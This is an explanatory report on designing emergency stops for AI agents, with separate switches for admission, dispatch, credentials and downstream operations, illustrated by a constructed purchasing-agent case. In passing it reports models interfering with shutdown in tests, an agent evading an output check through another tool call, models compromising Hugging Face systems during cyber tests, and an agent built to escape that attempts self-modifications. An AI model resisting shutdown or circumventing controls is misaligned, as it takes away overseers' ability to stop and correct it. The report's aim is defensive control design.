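# Emergency stops for AI agents: separate switches for admission, dispatch, credentials and downstream operations

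## What keeps running after an AI agent is told to stop

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on other systems, for example by sending e-mail, changing database records, placing orders or starting programs. The model produces only text, which has no effect on those systems until a program around the model, the agent runtime, acts on it. The runtime sends the model each request, reads the reply, carries out the actions the reply proposes, keeps the state of the work and repeats the cycle until the work is done. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program the harness and treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision".

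An emergency stop is the whole mechanism that halts an agent's work. In its simplest form it ends the runtime process, which is not enough because some of the work has moved elsewhere by the time anyone presses the button. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which an operator stops an agent, but a program the agent started to carry out a test task keeps running. Stops that work are already needed, since OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. An opinion piece in Gulf News cites August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, as well as end the agents' processes.

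The emergency stop examined in the following sections has four switches, one each for admission, dispatch, credentials and downstream operations. An operator can use each switch separately. The easiest way to see what each one does is to follow the path that a piece of work takes.

### The path of one piece of work

An order for replacement laptops, for example, may begin with an employee's request or one generated by an unattended schedule. The runtime first accepts or refuses the request, a decision called admission. An accepted request becomes a task and enters a queue. At this point, nothing has changed outside the runtime.

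Dispatch is the release of an accepted task or tool call for execution. When the order reaches the head of the queue, the runtime releases the task and sends the model a first request. The model may respond with a tool call (a request to run a particular tool, such as a price lookup at a supplier). The runtime releases that call too, returns the result and sends the model another request. Joshi defines a step as one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow it, and Joshi's harness stops a piece of work at about 100 steps. A single admission can therefore lead to a hundred or more dispatches, and a check at admission applies to none of them.

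*HALO* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, tested on drone control, that keeps admission and dispatch strictly separate. Its admission step handles parts of one model response, while admission in an emergency stop handles whole tasks, but the same reasoning applies. An admitted flight action is only a candidate for release. The map or the authorization behind it can change while it waits, so the protocol checks the action again immediately before release. The protocol's guarantee ends at the software interface that passes the action to the vehicle, so it doesn't cover what the vehicle then does.

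When the tool call reaches an outside system, it presents a credential, such as a token, key or role, that lets the agent, or something it started, act there. The outside system checks the credential and accepts or refuses the request. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which the agent holds no standing credentials. An intermediary program, the broker, checks each approved action against the current revocation state just before carrying it out. In one example, a firewall change is approved, but the revocation counter advances before the change runs, so the broker aborts it. An operator can therefore withdraw authority between approval and use, if something checks that authority at the moment of use.

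Once the outside system accepts the agent's request, the work becomes a downstream operation, which another system or agent carries out with its own queue and schedule. The result is an effect, a change outside the runtime such as a payment, an e-mail or a database write. The commit point comes before the effect is complete, and after that point the effect proceeds without any further permission check. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places the commit point where the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, for instance when it hands off an e-mail for delivery.

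A payment can reach its commit point well before the money moves. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, published by CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines "acceptance for settlement" as the stage at which a payment has passed all risk checks and other tests and can be settled under the system's rules. No later step checks whether the purchasing agent still has permission to buy laptops. European payment law also bars the payer, with exceptions, from revoking an order once the payer's bank has received it.

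A late effect is one that commits after the operator is told that the agent has stopped. Preventing late effects is the most important job of an emergency stop, because by then the operator is no longer looking for new effects.

### Work that outlives the process that started it

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines a "carrier" as anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise an agent's authority. It lists eleven kinds, including child processes, queue records, timers and reservations at an outside provider. Subagents, sessions, scheduled retries and callbacks each survive a stop for a different reason.

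A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts. If it runs inside the same runtime, the same dispatch check can hold it. If it belongs to another organisation, the caller has much less control over it. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating work from one agent to another, treats the receiving agent as opaque. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the caller gets a description of the agent, a task ID and the task's states, but no information about the agent's tools, memory or plan. The caller can request cancellation, but *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults among cooperating agents, notes that A2A has no command for cancelling all tasks at once. The operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time, with no guarantee that any cancellation will succeed.

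A session is a login or standing connection whose state the remote system keeps between requests. Long-running jobs can be similarly independent of the client. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents use tools, lets a server answer a slow request with a task ID. According to MCP's *Tasks* documentation, a client that crashes can resume later with the same ID. This works well for a software build or a large data import, but it also means that the job does not need the client to keep running. If the server receives a cancel request, it is "not obligated to stop the work".

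Scheduled retries are stored instructions to attempt a failed call again. If the timer is in a scheduler separate from the runtime, it fires even when the runtime is down. Lu describes a worse variant, in which a program starts a task as soon as it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent triggers that task, so the operator has to disable the task first.

A callback is a message that an outside system sends when its part of the work is done, often to a web address that the caller registered (a webhook). A2A supports callbacks so that the caller does not have to hold a connection open. Ghumare writes that the sender should retry if delivery fails and that the receiver should expect duplicates. If a supplier's confirmation arrives an hour after the stop, and the receiving program turns each confirmation into a new task, the purchase resumes without anyone restarting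 it.

### A constructed example: the purchasing agent

The following case is constructed, and later sections return to it. A company's purchasing agent takes requests from staff, compares suppliers, places orders and pays invoices. At 14:00 an operator stops it. At that moment:

- 40 requests have arrived that the runtime has not yet admitted;
- 12 admitted tasks wait in the queue;
- 5 tool calls are running;
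- 2 jobs are with another company's agent, which works under its own credentials;
- 1 retry of a failed call is due at 14:30;
- the purchasing agent's access token has 45 minutes left;
- 3 payments have the bank's acceptance but have not settled.

Counted separately, 23 pieces of work are in flight (12 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 3). In-flight work is work that the runtime admitted before the stop and that has not finished, been cancelled or otherwise been accounted for. The count excludes the 40 requests. It also excludes the token, which is not work, though any in-flight work with access to the token can use it.

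Suppose the operator closes one switch and leaves the other three open. The downstream switch sends cancellation requests for work already handed over. If the outside system that carries out the action allows it, the switch also activates a fence, which is a rule in that system that rejects requests made under withdrawn authority.

| Switch closed alone | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
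| Admission | The 40 waiting requests and any that arrive later | The 12 queued tasks, the 5 tool calls, the 2 delegated jobs, the 14:30 retry, the valid token and the 3 payments |
| Dispatch | The 12 queued tasks, the 14:30 retry, and further tool calls from tasks already under way | Admission of the 40 requests, which join the queue; the 5 tool calls, the 2 delegated jobs, the valid token and the 3 payments |
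| Credentials | Later requests that present the token to a system that checks it, including those from the 12 tasks and the retry | Admission and dispatch themselves; any of the 5 tool calls already past their credential check; the 2 delegated jobs and the 3 payments |
| Downstream operations | The 2 delegated jobs, if the other company's agent honours the cancellation; new effects at systems with an active fence | The 40 requests, the 12 tasks, the 5 tool calls and the retry, all of which can still reach systems without a fence; the valid token; the 3 payments, unless the bank can still recall them |

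Engineers close admission alone before routine maintenance, so that the system refuses new work and finishes the work it already has. In an emergency, the existing work is often the problem. Closing dispatch alone stops queued tasks from starting, but the queue can still grow. If the runtime admits all 40 requests, 52 tasks will be waiting when someone reopens dispatch.

The credentials row depends most on timing. If the operator waits 45 minutes for the token to expire at 14:45, the retry will still have a valid token when it fires at 14:30. Revoking the token at 14:00 blocks the retry, but it does not recall the 3 payments, because the bank has already checked and accepted them. Nor does it stop the 2 delegated jobs, because the other company's agent never needed that token. Meanwhile, the runtime keeps dispatching tasks that fail at their first outside call, and each failure may schedule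 another retry.

Stopping only the downstream operations, by contrast, doesn't prevent queued tasks from starting new ones. The operator can cancel both delegated jobs at 14:00, and one of the queued tasks can still delegate a third at 14:05.

The table also assumes complete mediation, meaning that every path to an effect passes through the check. If the retry timer calls the supplier directly instead of going through dispatch, the dispatch switch does not stop the retry, and the second row is wrong by one item. Real systems tend to have a few such paths, which people add for convenience and then forget.

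### Preventing new work and accounting for old work

Closing all four switches at 14:00 finishes only part of the operator's job. It keeps the 40 requests out, halts the queue, prevents the retry and makes the token useless. All of this prevents future work, and it can be done quickly because the operator can close a switch without knowing what work it blocks.

Someone has to account for each of the 23 in-flight items. The 12 held tasks need to be cancelled or marked for later release. The 5 tool calls may have finished, failed or committed in the seconds around the stop, and the runtime's record may not show which. The other company has to report what happened to the 2 jobs. Someone also has to ask the bank about the payments. If they have gone through and nobody wants the goods, the remedy is compensation, which means a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an effect that can no longer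 be cancelled. Gulf News describes the same problem with a hypothetical payment instruction, where the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop.

A task's status field is poor evidence that the task has stopped. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, reports a test in which a twelve-stage job received a cancellation request after its third stage. Every task was recorded as "cancelled", including those whose code never checked for cancellation and finished all twelve stages.

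Several reassuring signals together can also mislead. Zhu and Wang construct a case in which the controller receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the initiating token and detects that the local process has exited. All three observations are accurate, but a queue had accepted a message before the shutdown, and a remote worker can still turn an earlier reservation into a completed transaction.

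Operators need a list of what an agent has started to account for it all, and they cannot count on outside systems to supply one. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, reports that the July 2026 revision of MCP removed the method for listing tasks. A client that has lost its task IDs can no longer use that method to find the tasks it started. Lu proposes keeping a record of everything an agent starts or delegates, including the permissions involved, where the agent cannot alter it.

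Lu argues that when unsafe activity requires an immediate stop, the shutdown should happen first, without waiting for a check of what remains. A separate verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, and records what it could not resolve.

Both jobs aim at quiescence, the state in which it has been proven that the withdrawn authority can cause no further effects and that every earlier effect is accounted for. Zhu and Wang define quiescence relative to a single source of authority, so the other company's agent may keep working for its other customers after the purchasing agent's authority has ended.

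### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether a particular emergency stop does both jobs. A design argument, such as those of Park and colleagues and of He and Yu, shows where a check has to go and what must be true of the parts around it, but it cannot show that a company's own systems meet those conditions. He and Yu assume that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker, and one forgotten administrator key would make that assumption false.

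Formal proof covers every run of a model, including sequences of events that no tester would think to try, but it applies only to what the model includes. Zhu and Wang's results hold for registered systems when the protocol covers their paths to an effect. An outside service cannot contribute to a positive finding if it offers no sound way to query it, fence it or confirm an outcome.

In controlled experiments, Khan ran minimal workflows on six widely used open-source frameworks, without a language model, and observed tool effects that occurred after the caller had seen a cancellation. These experiments show that the failure happens and how. Khan measures separately how often it happens in ordinary use. Product and protocol documentation is evidence of what a supplier promises, and sometimes of what it declines to promise, as with cancellation in MCP, but an individual server may do better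 or worse than the documentation describes.

Incident reports describe real systems under pressure, in conditions nobody arranged, but they cover only what someone noticed and chose to publish, and the author is often the company whose controls failed. The most direct evidence about one organisation's own emergency stop is a drill, in which an operator stops an agent on purpose and counts what still goes through. The result applies to the configuration in place that day, so Lu asks for the check to be repeated whenever the relevant configuration changes.

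## The design argument for four separate switches

A switch in an emergency stop consists of a stored setting and at least one check that reads it. The check lets work through while the switch is open and refuses it while the switch is closed. The switch is in a third state, "closing", from the operator's command until every program that performs the check has confirmed the new setting. Closing may take milliseconds for a queue inside one company and far longer for suppliers' systems. If a display shows "closed" too early, some work may still take effect after the operator believes it has stopped.

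| Switch | Rule while closed | Where the check happens | What happens to in-flight work | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | The runtime accepts no new task | At the runtime's intake | Nothing | The operator reopens it, and waiting requests face the normal checks |
| Dispatch | No accepted task or tool call starts | Immediately before each start | Queued work waits; running calls continue | The operator reopens it, and each held item faces a fresh check |
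| Credentials | No system honours the withdrawn credential | At the broker or the receiving system, at each use | Work fails the next time it presents the credential | None; the issuer creates a new credential |
| Downstream operations | No fenced system performs an effect under the withdrawn authority | At the system that performs the effect, before the commit point | The operator fences it, cancels it, lets it finish or compensates for it | The fence stays in place against the old authority; new work arrives under new authority |

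### Admission and credentials

He and Yu state the admission rule as a formula. An operator can suspend a domain d, which may be a class of actions, a service or a region. For every proposed change C in that domain:

Suspended(d) ⇒ Admit(C) = False

He and Yu apply admission to each change an agent proposes. An emergency stop applies it to whole tasks, but the rule works the same way. Their gateway checks for a suspension before deciding which approvals a proposal needs, so sending the proposal to more lenient reviewers can't get it past the suspension. The rule also allows a partial stop. For example, a company could stop its purchasing agent from placing orders but still let it compare prices.

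The rule for credentials concerns a certificate Ω, which is a signed permission for one admitted change:

Revoked(Ω) ⇒ Execute(Ω) = False

The two rules act at different times. Suppose the gateway signs a certificate two seconds before 14:00 and an operator suspends the domain at 14:00. The suspension blocks later proposals, but the signed certificate stays valid until someone revokes it. He and Yu's incident procedure therefore suspends the domain and invalidates the certificates still waiting there. Neither rule affects a change that has already happened, which the system only marks for compensation.

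When He and Yu's broker can't obtain the current revocation state, for example during a network failure, it "fails closed" by refusing all high-consequence changes, such as new firewall rules. This makes the stop harder to defeat, but it also turns a network fault into an outage, which a company may accept for payments but not for a service that has to keep running. In the prototype, 95% of revocation updates reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds. The whole test ran on one workstation, with software standing in for the cloud services, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly revocation would take effect for a company whose suppliers and bank each check credentials on their own systems.

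An operator can reopen admission or dispatch, but a revoked credential should stay revoked. If the issuer made an old token valid again, every copy would work again, including any that nobody had found. He and Yu's revocation counter only moves forward, so an old certificate can never match it again. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing personal AI assistants, similarly lets the operator pause and resume an agent's session but makes a stop final.

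A company can also withdraw part of an agent's access. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, mainly from the bank Barclays, for controlling agents at run time. It proposes replacing write access with read-only access, and restricting any subagents in the same way so that the parent can't use them to get around the limit. Read-only access would let the purchasing agent's tools look up an order's status but not place new orders. It is a poor choice if the agent may be leaking data, because the agent could still read that data.

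### The last check before dispatch

A stop command often arrives while the runtime is halfway through processing a model's reply. Joshi compares checking for a stop once per step with checking before every tool start and every new model request. Checking once per step adds little overhead, but a tool can start after the stop arrives. If the model proposes a price lookup and two orders in one reply, and the stop arrives during the lookup, both orders still start. Checking before every tool start and model request prevents this but requires more checks.

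The HALO protocol puts the check as late as the software allows. Park and colleagues call it the final dispatch gate, and it releases an action only if four conditions hold at that moment:

- current conditions still support the action;
- every action it depends on has reached the required stage;
- the action is the same one that passed admission, with its content unchanged;
- its authorization is fresh and unused.

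The last condition relies on a one-dispatch token, which allows one particular action to be released once. The gate rechecks the action, uses up the token and calls the outside interface in one locked section of code, so a second process can't use the same token. An emergency stop adds a fifth condition, that the dispatch switch is open. The gate must also read the switch inside that locked section. If it reads the switch earlier, a call can still start after the operator sees "closed" on the display.

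The one-dispatch token also stops the purchasing agent's 14:30 retry, if the timer goes through the gate. The first attempt used up the token, so the retry needs a new authorization, which it won't get while dispatch is closed.

Park and colleagues tested the final gate by removing it. They replayed 72 cases in which the information supporting an action had gone out of date after admission. All 72 actions went through with the admission check alone, and none did when the final gate was added. In simulated drone flights, the figures were 50 out of 50 without the gate and 0 out of 50 with it. Because the researchers built these cases so that conditions changed after admission, the results show that an admission check misses such changes, but not how often they occur. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

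HALO also has a rule for release that an emergency stop can borrow. The protocol never revives a blocked action. A replacement must go through admission with current information and new authorization. If the purchasing agent's 12 queued tasks wait until the next morning, a price may have changed or an employee may have bought the laptop elsewhere. When the operator reopens dispatch, the system should check each task again before starting it.

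The model also needs an accurate account of the interruption, which Joshi lists as an open problem. When a stop closes a pending approval request, the harness reports the request to the model as "denied, do not retry". After the restart, an order that was still waiting for a manager's approval at 14:00 would look as if the manager had rejected it.

### Four ways to treat downstream work

Once work has reached another system, the right way to handle it depends mainly on whether it has passed its commit point and on who runs that system.

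**Fencing** needs no cooperation from the agent or anything it started, so it is the best way to meet Khan's rule that no further effect of the run lands after the caller observes the stop. The purchasing company can build a fence into its own order database, but not into the bank's systems.

Cancelling a job means asking whoever is doing the work to stop. *Airlock* compares the built-in controls of several agent frameworks and finds that stopping work already under way mostly depends on cooperation, and that killing the process is the only way to force it. The operator should therefore count a job delegated to another company as running until that company reports its outcome.

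**Letting work finish** is sensible when a half-finished operation would be worse than a completed one. *enclawed* stops agents only at set checkpoints between actions, because forced termination can leave shared data half changed. For example, one of the purchasing agent's 5 running calls might have recorded a supplier and a quantity in the order database, but not yet the delivery address. It is safer to give that call a few seconds to finish, with a deadline, than to leave an order with no address.

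A call that misses its deadline has an unknown outcome. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an HTTP error (a web server's failure response) does not prove that the call had no effect. Careful logging by the caller can't make up for a supplier that keeps no record for recognising duplicates. If an order times out, someone has to ask the supplier about it before anyone sends it again.

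**Compensating** happens after an action has taken effect. The usual method is the saga pattern (1987), which pairs each step of a long process with an action that offsets it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. For the purchasing agent, an unshipped order might be compensable, an order with a restocking fee partially compensable, and a confidential e-mail to the wrong supplier non-compensable.

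Someone also has to choose the compensating action in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for prompting a language model to find the compensating operation and its inputs, since the model may invent either. An emergency stop is a further reason for caution, because the model whose behaviour caused it would be choosing the remedy.

There is little published work to build on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. It found none that scored the reversal of a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed, which is the situation revoking a credential creates.

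### Why the settings have to be independent

Draining a queue before maintenance is the simplest case for separate switches. Admission has to be closed so that no new tasks arrive, while dispatch stays open so that the queued tasks can finish. A single switch would either stop both or leave both running.

Compensation needs a different combination. After the operator revokes the purchasing agent's token, someone may have to cancel orders and request refunds, and both actions need a credential. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, requires separate authorization for any compensation. He and Yu would likewise allow emergency operations only with a narrow scope, a short-lived certificate and a mandatory review afterwards. For the purchasing agent, a recovery credential could allow cancellations, refund requests and status checks on payments and delegated jobs, but not purchases.

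The recovery credential also needs its own route to the outside systems. If refunds went through the agent's runtime, the operator would have to reopen dispatch to send one, and the 12 held tasks could start at the same time. The fence also has to refuse requests made under the agent's old authority while accepting the refund request made under the new one.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives an example of a stop that makes no provision for recovery. An agent pays a holding deposit on a rental flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID, and a security monitor correctly ends the whole process. The user's data is safe, but the user loses the deposit and the application is incomplete. A person dealing with the agency could have negotiated, or decided to hand over the documents to save the deposit.

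Bhatia and Neuman propose writing the compensating action into the capability token, a credential that specifies what its holder may do, when the issuer creates it. Other companies' agents would then receive the remedy together with the authority. They anticipate the objection that compensation belongs in the plan for the work, and reply that authority to incur a real cost should come with authority to remedy it. For an emergency stop, their proposal would also need a way to revoke the power to buy without revoking the power to undo a purchase. If both powers are in a single token that is either valid or invalid, revoking it to stop orders also prevents refunds.

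Bhatia and Neuman want the system to ask the user before it aborts a task if aborting would cause an irreversible loss, such as a deposit that can't be refunded. In an emergency, asking first could delay the stop. Separate switches ease this conflict, because closing dispatch pauses the rental application without abandoning it. The user can then decide while the system sends nothing new, as long as the agency's deadline hasn't passed.

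The third reason for independence is that switches fail. Suppose that dispatch, credentials and the fence on the order database each fail to close once in 50 attempts. If the failures are independent, a queued order gets past all three once in 125,000 attempts (50 × 50 × 50). If the failures all come from a settings database that the three share, the order gets through once in 50. Each switch therefore needs its own copy of the stop setting and must block work when it can't read that copy.

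This overlap doesn't protect everything. Three checks apply to the 12 queued tasks, but the 2 delegated jobs depend only on the downstream switch, and the 3 payments depend on the bank. The delegated jobs deserve the most preparation, such as a tested way to cancel them and a named contact at the other company.

### The case for a single hard cut

The drawback of four switches is that an operator under stress may fail to close all of them and still believe that the agent has stopped. With two settings each, the switches allow 16 combinations, and only one closes everything. By contrast, ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machines, requires that "a single human action" start the stop and that the stop override all other functions (quoted in Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). A single switch is also quicker to use and simpler to build and teach.

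An emergency stop works well for an escalator, which becomes safe when it stops moving. Perez contrasts this with a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control and an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, accordingly distinguishes cutting power immediately (category 0) from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power (category 1). Agents can resemble either the escalator or the chemical plant. Wang and colleagues give the example of terminating a trading agent halfway through its work, which leaves financial positions without the trades meant to offset their risk.

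A stop with four switches can still have a single command, which addresses much of the argument for a single cut. One button can close all four, while each switch keeps its own state and reports its own result. Two seconds after the operator presses it, the display might show admission and dispatch as closed, and credentials and downstream operations as still closing. It might also show that three of four systems have confirmed the credentials closure, and that one delegated job has been cancelled but there is no answer about the other. A single status light would hide the unconfirmed system and job. The operator chooses a combination of switches only for slower tasks such as a drain, when there is time to think. No single button should reopen all four, because each switch has its own conditions for release.

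A single emergency stop also works only if the whole system runs on one power supply, and agents have no such supply. Perez observes that an agentic system can be halted at several points and that halting it at one doesn't halt the whole system.

The objection still holds in part. Four mechanisms need more maintenance than one, and a switch that nobody uses can stop working without anyone noticing. He and Yu concede that their signing keys, ledger and broker become valuable targets for an attacker. The shared button can also fail, so operators need a way to close each switch by hand. If an attacker controls the runtime, a dispatch check inside it gives no protection. The operator should then revoke credentials, cut the network and kill the process at once, and accept that some work will be left unfinished.

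### Finishing current tasks

In MI9, Wang and colleagues describe four levels of containment between normal running and termination: closer monitoring, a block on new plans, restricted tools, and isolation in a simulated environment where tool calls return realistic responses but have no outside effect. They keep emergency termination for critical violations that these measures fail to contain.

Of MI9's levels, the block on new plans is the closest to an orderly drain. The agent may finish its current tasks, but it can't start a new round of planning or change its goals until a person has reviewed it. Unlike a closed admission switch, which only keeps out new requests, the block limits what the agent can decide to do next within a task. It could therefore stop an agent that is buying one laptop from deciding to negotiate a contract for two hundred.

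Finishing a task is hard to distinguish from planning a new one when an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. If a supplier is out of stock, picking another might be part of the current task or might be a new plan. A strict rule that forbids such choices leaves the order half done, while a loose rule that allows them lets the agent carry on much as before.

The block also needs access to the agent's planning, but Wang and colleagues note that some frameworks expose mainly the agent's actions and little of the reasoning before them. A company can still use the dispatch switch for those agents, because that switch acts on tool calls.

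Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, in which a language model generated the agents' activity records. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations but scored only 0.578 for blocking attempts at run time, against 0.116 and 0.020 for the two comparison systems. These results measure how well MI9 recognises and blocks violations in synthetic records, not whether letting current tasks finish is safe in a live system, where the task in progress may be the harmful one. A company should let current tasks finish only when it has a reason to trust them, for example when the problem lies in a new type of request.

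### The order of operations

For the purchasing agent at 14:00, a reasonable sequence is:

1. Disable any program that would react to the agent's silence.
2. Close dispatch, then admission.
3. Activate the fences, request cancellation of the 2 delegated jobs and ask the bank about the 3 payments.
4. Revoke the agent's token.
5. Copy the runtime's memory and logs.
6. End the process.
7. Account for the 23 items in flight, and compensate where necessary.

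Dispatch closes before admission because, in the reverse order, some of the 12 queued tasks may start and place orders before dispatch closes. When dispatch closes first, some of the 40 requests may instead join a queue that isn't moving.

Revoking the token first blocks many actions at once, but it may also prevent the operator from cancelling the 2 jobs or asking about their progress. The other company may accept a cancellation only from the identity that delegated the job, and that identity may depend on the revoked token. Revocation can also interrupt a running call after it has placed an order with the supplier but before it has recorded the order in the company's accounts. The recovery credential solves the cancellation problem if it exists before the emergency and the other company already recognises it. With that in place, one command can carry out steps 2 to 4 almost together. Revocation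 should still come first when someone has stolen the token, because a thief's requests never pass through the company's dispatch check.

If the operator first copies the runtime's memory as evidence, and the copy takes ten minutes with dispatch still open, all 12 queued tasks may have started by 14:10. Killing the process first destroys whatever the runtime held only in memory, which may include the task IDs needed to find the 2 delegated jobs. Closing the switches does not kill the process, so the operator can stop the work and then copy the memory.

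The first step comes from Lu's coordinated shutdown pattern, in which a shutdown controller uses protected records of the agent's work to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. Before stopping the agent, it disables any task set to run if the agent goes silent.

Suppose a backup server checks for a signal from the purchasing agent every minute. If the signal stops, the server treats this as a crash and resumes the unfinished orders under its own credential. Killing the agent's process at 14:00 would trigger the backup by 14:01. Closing the four switches leaves the process running, so the signal may continue. But closing dispatch stops the signal if it is sent as a tool call, and revoking the agent's token stops it if it needs that token. A single stop command therefore has to disable the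 backup before closing any switch, which is possible only if someone has recorded that the backup exists.

Some services can't safely be interrupted. If the agent also reorders medical supplies for a clinic, stopping it could leave the clinic without them. In such cases, Lu requires a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops. This is the only step in the pattern that can delay an urgent shutdown, so the company needs to choose the replacement in advance, even if it is only a person with a telephone and a list of suppliers.

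Incomplete records make every step less precise. Lu notes that the shutdown may then interrupt unrelated tasks, because the controller can't tell which ones belong to the agent. Before a restart, Lu requires checking the configuration and reviewing any saved state the agent will reuse. For the purchasing agent, that means reading its stored notes and schedules before anyone issues a new token.

### From rules to working software

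None of these arguments can show that an implementation obeys the rules. A programmer may write code that reads the dispatch switch one line too early, outside the locked section, and the code will pass most tests because the gap lasts less than a millisecond. A supplier may agree to honour a fence and then leave it out of a new version of its ordering system.

Even a careful implementation can behave in ways its designer can't explain. Joshi designed a harness to start no tools and send no model requests after accepting a stop, and tested this at different phases of the work. One of the stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

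## Who and what controls the stop, apart from the agent

Joshi's harness runs the agent and carries out the stop, so a fault in it can affect both. The alternative is a control plane, a separate system that stores and enforces the state of the switches. For this to work, the agent must be unable to change that state, another component must hold the credentials, and the stop must work without the model's cooperation. A model may misread a stop instruction or follow hostile text instead, and some models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

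### Settings the agent cannot change

A safety check often runs in the same process as the agent. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) argue that the agent can always reach such a check, because code in the same process can replace it. They also cite a vendor's account of a production agent that avoided an output check without tampering with it, by taking the action through a different tool call.

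Their alternative is a separate program, the kernel, which must approve every consequential action before it happens. The agent can send requests to the kernel but can't write to its code, configuration or stored state. When engineers compile the kernel, they fix the kinds of request it accepts, so an agent can't register a new tool through the kernel's interface.

The design tries to achieve complete mediation by placing four checks between the agent and the kernel: at the network gateway, in the application, at each tool call and in the client library that contacts the kernel. Any of them can refuse an action. The software build fails if a check is missing, and a background program looks for actions that bypassed one.

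Every action has to wait for the kernel's answer. In a test with 20 simultaneous requests, 1% of answers took longer than about half a second. That delay hardly matters for a laptop order, but it would for fast trading. On the production host, the kernel met a limit of 10 milliseconds for 99% of answers.

Some rules have to change while the system runs, such as which software modules a worker program may load. A second program handles those changes and limits who can make them. It treats setting an empty list of rules as a privileged change, because an empty list means "allow everything". An emergency stop has a similar hazard if a missing record counts as an open switch, because anyone could then reopen the switch by deleting its record. A missing record should therefore count as closed.

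For the purchasing agent, the runtime's account would be able to read the switch settings, and only the operators' accounts could change them. But if the agent also has a tool for administering the company's cloud accounts, it could use that tool to give itself write access. So the company has to examine every tool and credential the agent can use, as well as the process it runs in.

### A connector that holds the credentials

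*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to credentials, in a design for business decisions such as insurance payouts. The model can propose an action, but it has no credentials and can't call an outside system directly. A controller compares the proposal with the case records and the company's policy. A program called the action connector holds the credentials and makes the call, but only if the controller has issued a current allowance (permission to proceed).

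The design also needs a manifest listing every action that changes a record or makes an external commitment for the company, and whether each action is reversible. An engineer controls the manifest, so the agent can't reclassify a payment as harmless.

Like He and Yu's broker, the connector makes a last check just before it calls the outside system. In the paper's main example, an agent approves an insurance claim at $4,800, under a rule that claims below $5,000 need no senior review. A revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The controller marks the earlier decision as stale, the connector holds the payment, and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. Restoring the old figure doesn't revive the allowance. An operator could stop an agent in the same way, by recording an event that makes all its outstanding allowances stale.

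Bhadane and colleagues tested the design by replaying 42 case histories they had written themselves, with scripted proposals in place of a live agent. In 15 cases, a later event invalidated an approval, and the design held the action in 14 of them. In the other case, the action had already gone out when the facts changed, so it needed compensation. A comparison system acted in all 15 cases, but the researchers had built it never to recheck an approval, so the result is weak evidence that the design beats other systems that check at dispatch. Because of the rechecks, people also had to review 14 of 43 proposed actions instead of 5.

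The guarantee covers only actions that go through the connector. Someone can still edit a database directly or use a payment system that the connector doesn't control. Bhadane and colleagues would allow emergency access outside the connector but log each use. They would also have engineers declare any worker program that the controller doesn't govern. In an emergency, an operator could use those declarations to see what to stop by hand.

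### Where an outside control can intervene

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* identifies seven points in an agent's working cycle at which an outside control can intervene:

1. plan formation;
2. context retrieval, when the agent reads documents or search results;
3. tool selection;
4. argument generation, when the agent fills in the details of a call;
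5. action commit, when the call leaves the system;
6. output return, when the tool's response comes back;
7. audit emission, when the system seals the record of the action.

At these points the control can allow or refuse, but it can also, for example, pause the agent, refer the decision to a person or reduce the agent's permissions.

The paper treats action commit as the last point at which an action can be blocked without compensating for it. The dispatch switch belongs immediately before this point. The downstream switch can sometimes act later than the dispatch switch, because a call may leave the system well before its commit point. For example, if a supplier holds an order in its queue for an hour, a fence or a cancellation can still stop it there.

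The purchasing agent's 5 running tool calls return their results after the stop at 14:00. A control on output return can hold these results so that the agent can't use them to plan its next step.

Plan formation is the most powerful of the seven control points because a control there could reject a whole sequence of actions before any of them begins. However, most current runtimes give outside controls the least explicit access at this point. An emergency stop therefore can't depend on access to plan formation, but a check at action commit works without information about the plan. The paper argues for its design but doesn't prove it formally, and the accompanying software implements only the core of the policy engine.

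### A test against an agent built to escape

Dobrin and Chmiel also tested their kernel on a harder case than a purchasing agent. They built a replica of a production system that modifies its own software, and ran an agent in it whose goal was to escape its controls. The agent attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. They then engaged the operator's stop by setting the agent's permitted level of autonomy to zero, and the kernel refused a further 300 modifications, 91 of them harmless.

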